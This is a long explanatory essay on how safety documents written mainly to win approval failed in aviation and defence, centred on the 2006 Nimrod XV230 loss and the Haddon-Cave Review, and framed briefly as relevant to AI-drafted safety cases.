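# Safety documents written to win approval in aviation and defence, and what they suggest about AI-drafted safety cases

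## How aircraft and military equipment are approved on paper

Before an airliner carries passengers or a military aircraft enters service, someone with the power to refuse must accept that it is safe. In civil aviation, this is done through certification, an authority's formal decision that a design meets the safety rules that apply to it. The British armed forces use a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In both systems, the people who decide work largely from documents, most of them written by the organisation seeking approval. Official inquiries have found that some of these documents were accepted even though a serious danger had been left unexamined, wrongly described, or recorded but not acted on. Those findings now matter outside aviation too, because AI developers have begun to write safety cases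 and language models can draft them in large numbers.

### Why the evidence is mostly paper

Inspectors can measure a part or fly the aircraft, but for the worst failures somebody has to calculate how likely they are. Such a failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to accumulate that many. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance to manufacturers, also explains that exhaustive testing may be impossible for systems that share functions and data, because nobody can determine every state such a system might enter.

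The rule for aircraft systems has long required applicants to show compliance primarily by analysis, as the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* noted in 1988. In 1982, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* had offered structured analysis to help officials who could not tell from a design review what a failure would do. The analysis was meant to supplement their judgement, not replace it.

The applicant supplies the analysis and nearly everything an official would need to check it. The computer scientist Tim Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, listed this "knowledge imbalance" among the reasons for having safety cases, since developers know more about their products than regulators do. The applicant's engineers chose the design over the alternatives, and they know which failure rates were measured and which were guessed. An authority would need a second design team to know as much. Its reviewers can check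 the arithmetic and ask difficult questions, but they will struggle to spot a failure that the applicant never listed.

### Civil certification, step by step

The applicant starts with a certification plan, which lists the rules that apply to the design and how the applicant proposes to show compliance with each one. The methods include analysis, ground tests, flight tests, simulator sessions and comparison with equipment already in service. Once the authority agrees to the plan, the applicant files evidence and seeks a finding of compliance for each rule. When the findings are complete, the authority issues a type certificate for the design.

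For an aircraft's systems, the main evidence is the system safety assessment, which shows that each failure is rare enough given the harm it could do. Engineers first ask what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or worked wrongly. They give every resulting failure a severity class, which sets how rare the failure must be. Then they look for causes. A fault tree works down from a failure to the combinations of broken parts that could produce it, while a failure modes and effects analysis works up from each part to its effects. Engineers also search for common causes, such as a fluid leak or a maintenance error, that could disable two supposedly independent channels at once. The finished assessment should include the assumptions, the sources of the failure rates and every action that pilots or mechanics must take for the analysis to hold.

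The FAA's current classes and targets run as follows, with a further class for failures that have no effect on safety.

| Severity class | Effect | Target per flight hour | Usual depth of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra work for the crew | No calculation required | Appraisal of the design and installation |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or significant extra work; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or rarer | Often a comparison with similar equipment, or a qualitative assessment |
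| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to be reliable, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million or rarer | Detailed analysis, usually with calculated probabilities |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or rarer | The same detailed analysis, plus proof that no single failure can cause it |

These targets are averages over the life of the whole fleet. The word "about" in them means that the FAA may accept a calculated figure up to twice the major target, or three times either of the stricter ones. European rules had the hazardous class for decades before the FAA added it to the American regulation in August 2024. Until then, the FAA had worked with an implied "severe major" grade.

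The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that roughly a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that all such causes together should produce a severe accident no more than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed, without counting, that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which was one in a billion flight hours. The FAA still uses this figure but cautions that a low calculated probability is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

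A hypothetical example shows how the class assigned to a failure affects a design. In cruise, a pump moves fuel into a tank in an aircraft's tail to improve the balance. A sensor stops the pump when the tank holds enough. Once in 100,000 flight hours, the sensor sticks and the pump keeps running, which makes the tail heavier.

If the engineers judge that the pilots will notice and switch off the pump with some extra work, the failure is major. A single sensor meets the target for major failures, and the service record of a similar sensor may be enough evidence. If they judge that the pilots would be badly overloaded, the failure is hazardous, and the sensor alone fails a hundred times too often. The designers therefore add an independent cut-off switch, which also fails once in 100,000 hours and which mechanics test every 100 hours. At any moment, the switch has about a 1 in 2,000 chance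 of having already failed, so the sensor and switch are out of action together about once in 200 million hours, which is well within the hazardous target.

If the aircraft could become uncontrollable before the pilots react, the failure is catastrophic, and once in 200 million hours is five times the permitted rate. Testing the switch before every five-hour flight reduces the rate to about once in 4 billion hours. The designers must also show that no single fault, such as the loss of a shared power supply, can make both devices fail.

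So the hardware, the maintenance schedule and the amount of analysis all depend on an early judgement about pilots. The FAA acknowledges that failures have to be classified qualitatively, and it does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. An analyst may assume that the crew will respond correctly if the signs of trouble are recognisable and the workload is not excessive. The FAA expects applicants to check such assumptions with pilots and human-factors specialists, and in a simulator if the situation is complicated. Even so, an error at this step tends to go unnoticed, because rating a failure as less severe than it is also reduces the later analysis that might have exposed the mistake.

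### Who makes the findings

In delegated certification, an authority lets people outside it, often the manufacturer's employees, make findings of compliance on its behalf. US law allows the FAA to appoint qualified private persons for this work and to withdraw the appointment. Some delegates are individual engineers. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA instead authorises a company to run a unit that makes findings for the FAA, and the company nominates the unit's staff. Boeing runs the best-known ODA unit.

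In either arrangement, industry pays the delegate, through a salary from the manufacturer or a fee from the applicant. The authority keeps the power to write the rules, decide which findings to delegate, supervise the delegates and issue the type certificate.

There is a decent argument for delegating findings to people inside the company. A delegate can talk directly to the person who ran the test, which narrows the knowledge gap more than any visiting official could, and the authority need not employ a specialist in every technology. The obvious worry is that the delegate's employer wants a particular answer and controls the delegate's career. A less obvious worry is that the authority will want to make the findings that matter most for safety itself, but it relies partly on severity classes proposed by the applicant to identify them.

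### The British military system

British military practice grew out of a different legal tradition. Until 1974, most British workplace safety law consisted of detailed rules that officials wrote for particular industries after accidents. The Health and Safety at Work Act of that year instead set general duties and left employers to work out how to meet them. Safety cases spread through high-risk industries and became a legal requirement offshore after an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, killing 167 people. The job of arguing that equipment was safe moved to the operator, who knows how it is used and whose own people are in danger.

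The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* explains why the civil method does not suit military aircraft. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue that their own part is safe. That works because airlines fly in a stable and well-understood setting. A military aircraft may refuel in mid-air one week and fly low over a desert the next, so one owner has to cover the aircraft, people and surroundings in a single argument. A simple risk assessment would miss how dangers from all three combine, according to the Authority's *RA 1205*, the regulation that makes the safety case compulsory.

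The official responsible for buying an aircraft owns the first versions of its safety case, which have to show that the aircraft could be operated safely and how the evidence will be gathered. A separate case covers test flying. Before the aircraft enters service, ownership passes to an operating duty holder, a named person in the command that will fly it, who must keep the case up to date.

The core of a safety case is a claim that the aircraft is safe to operate and that its crews operate it safely. The writers break this claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence, and many draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for linking claims to evidence. In the manual's example, a training unit cannot truthfully claim that all aircrew are qualified, because it flies with unqualified people on board every day. The writers have to claim instead that everyone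 is either qualified or under instruction from a qualified instructor, and they need records to prove it. Working this way, writers discover things about the operation that they had not thought through.

Alongside the argument, the project team keeps a hazard log, a running list of identified dangers that records the severity, likelihood, controls and status of each. Ministry of Defence guidance (MOD, 2019) distinguishes hazards from risks. A fuel pipe beside a hot duct is a hazard, and the risk combines the likelihood that it causes a fire with the harm the fire would do. *System Safety Risk Management* (DE&S, 2019), from the ministry's procurement arm, sets out the sequence: identify the hazards, assess the risks, then reduce the remaining risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

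Unlike the civil targets, ALARP is not decided by a number. The duty holder compares the risk with the money, time and trouble that a further safety measure would take, and may stop only when these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The MOD (2013) adds lost military capability to this comparison. The remaining risk must separately be tolerable, so a danger does not become acceptable merely because it is too expensive to fix. This flexibility suits equipment with no civilian equivalent, but it makes the result depend heavily on the judgement of whoever makes the estimates.

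The ministry both creates these risks and regulates them, so it keeps the Military Aviation Authority organisationally separate from the commands that fly. The Authority also looks for independent assurance of each safety case, but lets the owner choose who provides it, so long as commercial pressure, peers or rank do not unduly influence the assessor. Delegation in civil aviation raises the same concern about commercial pressure, but military assessors may also be influenced by rank.

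### Accepting a risk that remains

Sometimes a danger remains after every reasonable measure has been taken, or the fix is two years away and the aircraft has to fly now. Risk acceptance is a named official's signed decision to operate with such a known danger. Issue 9 of the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1210*, replaced by Issue 10 in 2026, gives duty holders a personal duty of care towards the people their operations affect. They cannot delegate this duty, and under *RA1210 Issue 7* they "shall always remain accountable" for the risks to life in their area. They must also document who owns each risk and how serious risks are referred to a more senior duty holder.

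Signing to accept a risk is not improper in itself. Armed forces take risks on purpose, and the Military Aviation Authority says one benefit of a good safety case is that commanders can knowingly accept more risk in return for more operational output. But the signature does not make the aircraft any safer. Its value depends on whether the signatory had an accurate description of the danger and a real option to refuse. Civil certification has no close equivalent. The FAA can grant an exemption or find that an unusual design is equally safe, but a manager at the manufacturer cannot make a design acceptable by signing for the risk of a catastrophic single failure.

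### What makes a document compliance-driven

Many safety rules exist because people died. People who write about failed safety documents often use "compliance" as a term of abuse, which is unfair to those rules. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule behind the current classes, responds to accident investigators' recommendations on rudder systems, jammed flight controls and worn parts. It also closes a gap that allowed the FAA to certify an airliner on which a hidden failure and just one more could together be hazardous or catastrophic. An engineer who follows the rule benefits from the lessons of accidents she never had to investigate, and a document that shows she followed it is useful.

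A compliance-driven document is a safety document shaped mainly by what will get it accepted, and little by what its authors need to find out. The test is whether the document would have changed if the danger had been different. Suppose the engineers with the tail tank classify the stuck sensor as "major" because an earlier model's assessment did, although the new tank holds twice as much fuel. They would have copied the same entry for a tank of any size. If they had timed pilots' responses in a simulator, a bigger tank might have led them to a different classification. The entry alone may not show which method they used, because both could produce the same wording.

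Applicants can legitimately copy from earlier safety work. The FAA accepts similarity as evidence for many major failures, provided the applicant identifies how the two systems differ and explains why the old service record still applies. A document can meet the definition even if its writer acted in good faith and its conclusion is correct, because a copied entry can be right by luck. A wrong conclusion is not enough to meet it, because an honest investigation can also miss something.

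A reviewer with one finished document often can't apply the test, but can look for symptoms. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), guidance for British nuclear inspectors, repeats the Nimrod Review's complaint about safety cases drawn up for "compliance only" and adds problems the regulator has seen itself. Writers decide what to do and attach the ALARP justification afterwards. They cite impressive probability analyses, built on thin data, as grounds for doing nothing. The expert judgement they cite usually supports the claim, though the regulator points out that sound judgement must sometimes go against the applicant. This is easier to check across fifty documents than in one. If the experts have never concluded that a claim fails, their agreement is weak evidence for any of the claims.

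## The Nimrod safety case, 2001 to 2009

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its loss led to the review that British nuclear inspectors learn from. About eighteen months before the crash, the manufacturer and a Ministry of Defence (MOD) team had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. They had listed the danger that probably destroyed XV230 as Hazard H73 and graded it tolerable.

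The Defence Secretary, Des Browne, ordered an independent inquiry under Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that military safety cases had produced a culture of "paper safety", his name for documents that declare a system safe without making it safer.

### Fuel, a hot duct and an unprotected bay

XV230 took off at 09:13 GMT and later received 22,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker in mid-air. At 11:11, about 90 seconds after refuelling, the crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay, according to Browne's statement to Parliament in BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2007). *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes what followed. Smoke entered the cabin, and within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen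 masks, declared an emergency and turned towards Kandahar. Their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterwards, a Harrier pilot flying above reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

The crew had no chance of controlling the fire. It started in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment in the lower fuselage that they could not reach in flight and that had no automatic fire suppression. They did not realise at first how serious it was because the aircraft had too little fire-reporting equipment, according to FlightGlobal's report on the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

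Enemy forces near the crash site cut short the examination there, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The Board spent seven months reconstructing the accident from photographs and recovered recording equipment, but British and American investigators both confirmed its main conclusions. In the Review's executive summary, republished by a training company as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave wrote that there could be "no doubt" that a hot-air duct in the bay ignited the fuel. He was less sure how the fuel got there. He thought an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source and a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely.

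Three design changes over about twenty years had brought fuel and heat together. Around 1969 Hawker Siddeley, the original manufacturer, fitted the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another so that crews could shut engines down in flight and restart them. The duct ran through the bottom of the bay, close to fuel pipes, according to the engineering society SPE's summary of the case.

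Around 1979, British Aerospace added the Supplementary Conditioning Pack (SCP), an air-conditioning unit that took its air from the duct. The pipes, which could reach 400 degrees, now stayed hot during normal flight as well as during engine starts. Around 1989, British Aerospace made mid-air refuelling a permanent feature. If the No. 1 tank overfilled, fuel could leave through a blow-off valve just ahead of the bay, run back along the outside of the fuselage and get back in through joints and seals.

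The Military Aviation Authority tells writers of safety cases that it is "at least as likely as not" that nothing on XV230 failed. The valve may have released excess fuel and the duct carried hot air, just as their designers intended. An engineer who asks only how each component might break could easily miss a fire of this kind. To find it, someone has to examine each compartment and ask how the things in and around it could affect each other.

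### Four years of work and a handover

British regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. By then BAE Systems, the successor to both manufacturers, had been working on the Nimrod's safety case for more than a year. BAE carried out the first two phases of analysis. In the third, the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the MOD office responsible for supporting the fleet, had to deal with the risks BAE had left outstanding. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to the Review's figures as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

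BAE finished its two phases with 40% of the hazards still "Open", meaning nobody had yet shown they were under control, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning they had no grade of risk. The two groups overlapped, since H73 was in both. For many of these hazards, BAE only vaguely recommended "further work".

A customer who learns that four hazards in ten remain open can pay for more work or restrict how the aircraft flies in the meantime. But at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task properly. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified, and he said this raised questions about its ethical culture. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during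 a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

Either customer could have discovered the truth by reading BAE's reports. The project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, with little supervision, and did not read the reports carefully. It also failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ never clarified its own role. It sent a badly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

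The project team and QinetiQ both relied on what BAE told them, so their approval of the safety case added no new information about the aircraft. Endorsement by all three organisations must still have looked reassuring from outside. QinetiQ was a separate company with no part in the design, but its independence made little difference because nobody there read the documents.

### Hazard H73

Hazard H73 was the risk of a catastrophic fire started by the cross-feed duct and the air-conditioning pipework attached to it. The entry was open and unclassified when BAE handed it over, which was accurate because nobody had properly assessed the hazard.

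The project team then had to "sentence" it, the MOD's term for deciding how serious a risk is. A fuel fire that the crew cannot reach is likely to kill everyone on board, so it would have been hard to argue for a lower severity, and the decision depended almost entirely on likelihood. Group Captain George Baber, the team's leader, later told the inquest that an explosion in the bay had been graded "improbable" and should have had a higher grade, which would have required further action, Army Technology reported. According to a BBC story that a pilot copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, Baber said the decision was made at a meeting in August 2004.

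In his summary, Haddon-Cave gives a slightly different sequence, in which BAE handed the hazard over without a classification and the project team graded it afterwards, on a basis he called "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". In both accounts, the people responsible judged the fire much less likely than they should have. The project team gave H73 the final grade "Tolerable". On the MOD's side, Haddon-Cave held three people primarily responsible for the team's failures: Baber, the head of air vehicle and the safety manager. He also named three managers at BAE and two at QinetiQ.

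The Military Aviation Authority has described how the safety case dealt with a fire in this part of the aircraft, and where it was wrong. The last column of the table below suggests how a checker could have found each error.

| What the writers recorded or left out | What was true of the aircraft | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system reduced the danger | The bay had neither | Look in the bay |
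| The cross-feed duct was in use only during engine start | It fed the air-conditioning pack routinely throughout flight | Ask a Nimrod crew |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some sections had none, and some of it was in poor condition | Inspect an aircraft in service |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 | Count the leaks in the maintenance records |
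| Nothing about fuel reaching the bay from the blow-off valve | Earlier incidents had shown fuel leaving the valve during refuelling and re-entering the fuselage further back | Search the incident reports |

The leak rate is perhaps the most surprising of these, because the writers said it came from in-service data. If it applied to the whole aircraft, a fleet of twenty Nimrods flying continuously would have had about one leak every six years.

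Errors like these also multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fuel gets into the bay once in 1,000 flying hours. An analyst believes that the duct is hot for only 1% of the flight and that the suppression system puts out 99 fires in 100, so he estimates an uncontrolled fire once in 10 million hours. If the duct is actually hot throughout the flight and there is no suppression system, the rate is once in 1,000 hours, ignoring the chance that the fuel misses the hot surface. The two errors together make the fire look 10,000 times rarer than it is. The Military Aviation Authority adds that the belief in a suppression system that did not exist may have discouraged people from thinking further about the fire.

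By the previous section's test, a safety document is compliance-driven if it would have read the same had the danger been different. Much of what the writers recorded about this bay is compliance-driven in that sense. A statement that suppression would deal with a fire could be written about a bay with or without a suppression system. The "Open" status that BAE gave H73 was better, because it reflected a real gap in what the analysts knew. The project team replaced it with "Tolerable", which made the hazard log less accurate even though it looked more complete.

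Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. This is fairly convincing, although claims about what would have happened are usually hard to support. The checks in the table would have taken little effort, and most of them needed no specialist knowledge of safety analysis. Nobody had to work out the exact route the fuel took, because it would have been enough to recognise that fuel leaked often, that the duct was hot for most of the flight and that nothing in the bay could put out a fire.

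In November 2004 the air-conditioning duct on another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured in service. The handover meetings had already taken place, but the safety case was not finished until March 2005. Haddon-Cave said the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave found that the people who produced the safety case widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. On that view, the safety case recorded what everybody already knew, and a missing classification was a clerical problem. On the whole, they were not trying to hide a danger they knew about.

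The Nimrod had a long and distinguished service record, which is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems when the accident in question is rare. By a standard statistical rule, if an accident has not happened in a given number of flying hours, its true rate is probably below three divided by that number, with 95% confidence. For example, twenty aircraft that each fly 500 hours a year would accumulate 300,000 hours in thirty years. If the accident never happened in that time, the record would show only that its rate is below about one in 100,000 hours. To show that the rate is below one in a million hours, the fleet would have to fly for 300 years without the accident.

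Part of the Nimrod's record also came from before the aircraft was modified. The air-conditioning pack was added around 1979 and the permanent refuelling equipment around 1989, so the combination that probably destroyed XV230 had existed for at most about sixteen years when the safety case was finished. During that time the aircraft were ageing, and from the late 1990s the RAF used them more heavily, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

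The Nimrod's record contained warnings. Nimrods had leaked fuel since the 1970s without catching fire, and people came to regard leaks as normal. Haddon-Cave called this "normalisation of deviance", a term from studies of the Space Shuttle accidents for the way each warning that leads to nothing makes the next one easier to ignore. According to FlightGlobal, the Board of Inquiry had found that the MOD failed to fully recognise the risks of fuel leaks for about two decades.

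Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The crews and mechanics were best placed to challenge the assumption, because any of the crews could have explained that the duct was hot throughout the flight, and the mechanics dealt with the leaks.

### Twelve shortcomings

Haddon-Cave also criticised MOD safety cases other than the Nimrod's. He listed twelve shortcomings that he attributed to "a significant proportion" of the MOD's safety cases, a phrase that does not specify how many. The nuclear regulator, ONR, reproduces the full list for its inspectors.

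Several of the complaints are about how hard the documents were to read. They were too long and obscurely written, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, so readers could not pick out the most serious. They also cost far more than the risks justified. One BAE employee who worked on the Nimrod safety case called the material "bumpf". The documents were long partly because consultants needed to justify their invoices, and a thick report had what Haddon-Cave called a "thud factor" when it landed on the desk.

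Other complaints explain why the writers knew so little about the aircraft. Project teams routinely outsourced safety cases to consultants, some of whom may never have seen the type of aircraft they wrote about. The consultants got little or no help from the people who flew and maintained it. For an old aircraft, they often did what Haddon-Cave called archaeology, digging through design and compliance papers from decades earlier. They described the aircraft as its designers had drawn it and ignored its age. In the Nimrod entry on insulation, for example, the insulation was there on paper, but only somebody who looked at a real aircraft would have known about the gaps.

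Under "compliance only", Haddon-Cave described safety cases that existed because a regulation required them. They followed the same format each time and tended to conclude, as the customer or designer wanted, that the equipment was safe. He called the work a "secretarial exercise" and said that secretaries at outside consultancies had prepared some of the documents. If someone with no engineering knowledge can produce an acceptable safety case by following the format, whoever accepts it is checking the format rather than the engineering.

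The London Review of Books compares the Nimrod safety case with the hygiene plan of a butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of illness. Food businesses must analyse their hazards and identify where they control them. The butcher's plan listed awards he had not won and cooling speeds that were physically impossible. It did not consider bought-in products, and errors in handling those caused the outbreak. The inspectors failed to notice these faults. Like the Nimrod safety case, the plan described controls that did not exist and left out the hazard that mattered.

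A related shortcoming was the "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which the writers set out to argue that the equipment was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave warned that diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) can encourage this, because the top claim is usually that the system is safe and everything below supports it. He had seen some several yards long and thought people found false comfort in their complexity. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two specialists at the University of York, had suggested a different top claim, that the risks are controlled, with the areas that still need work marked, which gives the writer a place to record open hazards.

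Audits could have caught some of this, but Haddon-Cave found that they tended to examine how people produced a safety case and not its substance. A process auditor checks whether there is a hazard log, whether the right meetings took place and whether the right people signed. Such audits are still useful, and a good one should have revealed that the Nimrod project team had not followed its own safety management plan. But an auditor could have completed every check without finding out that the bay had no fire suppression, because that requires comparing statements in the safety case with the aircraft.

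Finally, nobody used the documents once they were finished. Haddon-Cave found them sitting on shelves, and the Nimrod safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton, near Manchester. A mechanic at Kinloss who knew that the leak rate was wrong would have had no practical way to see or correct the figure.

### What Lord Cullen had found on the railways

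The MOD could have read much of this criticism before the Nimrod work was finished. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who had investigated the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, led the inquiry into the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people. His reports on the collision began to appear in 2001, the year BAE started work on the Nimrod safety case.

Train operators also had to produce safety cases, and Cullen thought these were becoming bureaucratic. He thought a safety case did not need every detail of how a company had assessed each risk, as long as it explained the methods and included references to the rest. He also found that operators wrote safety cases mainly to satisfy the regulations, when they should have used them as working documents to improve their safety controls.

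The operators also relied too heavily on consultants. An assistant chief inspector of railways told the inquiry from personal experience that using consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective", and that the process would not work unless companies did it themselves and involved everyone concerned. Senior executives said they had been surprised by how much their employees could contribute. The consultancy Entec argued in a report commissioned by Cullen that employees who help to produce a safety case feel they own it, and so take its arguments more seriously.

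Major Holden, a former railway inspector, complained in his evidence that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and did not check what was happening in practice. He thought some lacked the skills to do more. Others may have believed their only job was to check whether the operator was complying with the safety case the regulator had already accepted. They seldom asked whether that safety case was adequate.

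The railways had the same problems as the MOD, with different companies, equipment and regulators, so it is hard to blame the Nimrod safety case entirely on a few careless individuals. A public inquiry can also describe a problem accurately without preventing it elsewhere. BAE and the MOD spent the next four years producing a safety case with most of the faults on Cullen's list.

### Who was to blame, and since when

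Haddon-Cave blamed individuals by name, but he also gave considerable weight to the conditions they worked in. The Review's thirteenth chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, traces these conditions to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998. The MOD's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years while being repeatedly reorganised. The RAF lost its post of Chief Engineer. Baber's project team had to find savings, support two wars and keep the Nimrod flying beyond its planned retirement, because its replacement was late. The MOD also removed a layer of senior officers above Baber, who said he felt "abandoned". A former senior officer told the inquiry that people in the organisation had once needed to master airworthiness, but by 2004 ambitious officers had to master their budgets instead.

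Haddon-Cave thought this partly explained the failures of Baber and his colleague Wing Commander Michael Eagles, but did not excuse them. He also severely criticised the two officers who had run the logistics organisation, General Sir Sam Cowan and Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger. But he rejected the coroner's widely reported remark that the MOD had a "cavalier approach to safety". He thought the problems lay in the ministry's structure, culture and procedures, and that people had not been indifferent.

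At the inquest, Baber emphasised the aircraft's design. He said that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw", and that nobody would have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew later. The first point is true, and Haddon-Cave agreed with it. The second is a weaker defence than it sounds, because a safety case is supposed to identify such hazards in advance, and the information about the duct and the leaks was available at the time.

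David Hill, a critic of the MOD's record on airworthiness, argues in *The validity of the Nimrod Review* that Haddon-Cave started the story too late. Hill traces the failures to an RAF supply policy that dates from 1987 and came into force in January 1988. Senior officials continued the policy through the 1990s, although internal auditors regularly told them that it was running down the airworthiness system. Hill says Haddon-Cave had this evidence but neither used it nor explained why he had rejected it. Hill also defends Baber. The regulations already required a continuous safety case for the Nimrod, so Baber should have inherited one. By commissioning one, he did more to meet his legal obligations than his predecessors had, even though BAE and his own staff then did the work badly.

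Haddon-Cave's own chapter offers some support for the earlier date. An RAF team that reviewed the Nimrod's airworthiness reported in July 1998, before the cuts of the following years could have had any effect. It found low manning, declining experience and a force trying to get "a quart out of a pint pot". The officials who discussed its report dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The decline had evidently begun before 1998, although this does not show that the 1988 policy caused it.

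Hill's argument does less to change the verdict on H73. If he is right, more senior people share the blame for the state of the system, and Baber deserves some credit for starting the work. But a supply policy from the 1980s does not explain why the project team graded a catastrophic fire as tolerable without reading the analysis carefully.

### Whether to keep safety cases at all

Haddon-Cave wrote that the Nimrod's safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He also said that military safety cases in general had become positively dangerous because they lulled people into a false sense of security. A reader could conclude from this that safety cases do more harm than good, since people might have been more wary of an aircraft without one.

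*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, as the best-known critic of safety cases. Several of her objections resemble Haddon-Cave's, including confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. If she is right, better staff and more careful reading would have helped the Nimrod team only to a limited extent, because the task itself led them to look for evidence that the aircraft was safe.

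Haddon-Cave drew a different conclusion. He told the nuclear engineers in 2017 that safety cases were "invaluable tools in modern risk management" as long as people used them to think about risks and did not treat them as a "comfort blanket". The Nimrod evidence cannot really settle the disagreement. BAE's analysts listed the duct fire as a hazard and left it open, which might not have happened without a safety case. But the project team then had a form to complete, and completing it removed the only sign that something was wrong. Haddon-Cave recommended that the MOD keep safety cases, write them in-house with the people who flew and maintained the equipment, and rename them "Risk Cases".

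## British reforms after Nimrod and the Ajax armoured vehicle

In October 2009 Haddon-Cave advised that safety cases should be "SHAPED": succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" meant written in-house, and "accessible" meant that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft could open and use the finished case. He also renamed them "Risk Cases", hoping the new title would remind writers to look for danger.

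Brevity had a safety purpose too, because the people who approved the Nimrod case had not read it properly and would have had less excuse if it had been thirty pages long. But readers of a short document have to trust the writer's choice of what to leave out. The Military Aviation Authority handles this by separating the safety case, which contains the full argument and evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises the case at a particular time and includes references to the rest.

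### A new regulator and an old name

The MOD accepted most of the recommendations and set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. The Authority works under a charter from the Defence Secretary and regulates every aircraft on the military register, including those that contractors fly. Haddon-Cave had also wanted individual commanders to answer for safety, and the Authority's manual cites him when it explains why duty holders are responsible for the safety argument.

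The MOD refused to rename safety cases. Refusing was defensible because the term was already in the title of the 1992 offshore regulations and used across other industries, and a separate military term would have made it harder to borrow from them. But Haddon-Cave had hoped a new name would break the habit of starting from the conclusion that a system is safe and working down. Writers still do this because the Authority expects the top claim to be one of safety.

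The manual compares the owner of a safety case to a defence lawyer, who must explain to a jury why the evidence supports the client. Unlike a defendant, who is presumed innocent, the aircraft is not presumed safe. The comparison is good, but courts can tolerate one-sided argument because a prosecutor has the job of attacking it. For a military aircraft, that job falls largely to assessors whom the owner chooses.

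### What an air system safety case must contain

The Military Aviation Authority suggests that writers start with five questions. What are we looking at, and where will people use it? What could go wrong? How bad could it be? What have people done about it, or what could they do? What happens if it goes wrong anyway? The answers must cover the people and procedures as well as the aircraft and the ground systems it depends on.

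In the Authority's model, a safety case has five parts: the operating context, the management of hazards, compliance with regulations, confidence in the case itself, and a working system for managing safety. An owner who shows only that the aircraft meets the regulations has completed just one of these parts, so the model directly addresses Haddon-Cave's complaint about "compliance only" documents.

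The Authority puts context first, following Tim Kelly, who held that nobody can argue that a system is safe without stating how people will use it. The Nimrod safety case assumed that the cross-feed duct was in use only during engine start. If the writers had listed this as a condition of the fire argument, anyone who knew that the duct was also used at other times could have seen that this undermined the argument.

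Kelly had also complained that teams often write the safety case after settling the design, when the case can no longer influence it. The manual sets out his remedy of writing the case in three stages. A preliminary case explains how the project will meet its safety requirements, an interim case follows the first design, and an operational case brings together the full argument just before the system enters service.

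A template would make the manual easier to use, but the Authority does not provide one because it does not want writers to fill it in with little thought. Haddon-Cave had criticised this kind of form-filling.

### What the audits still found

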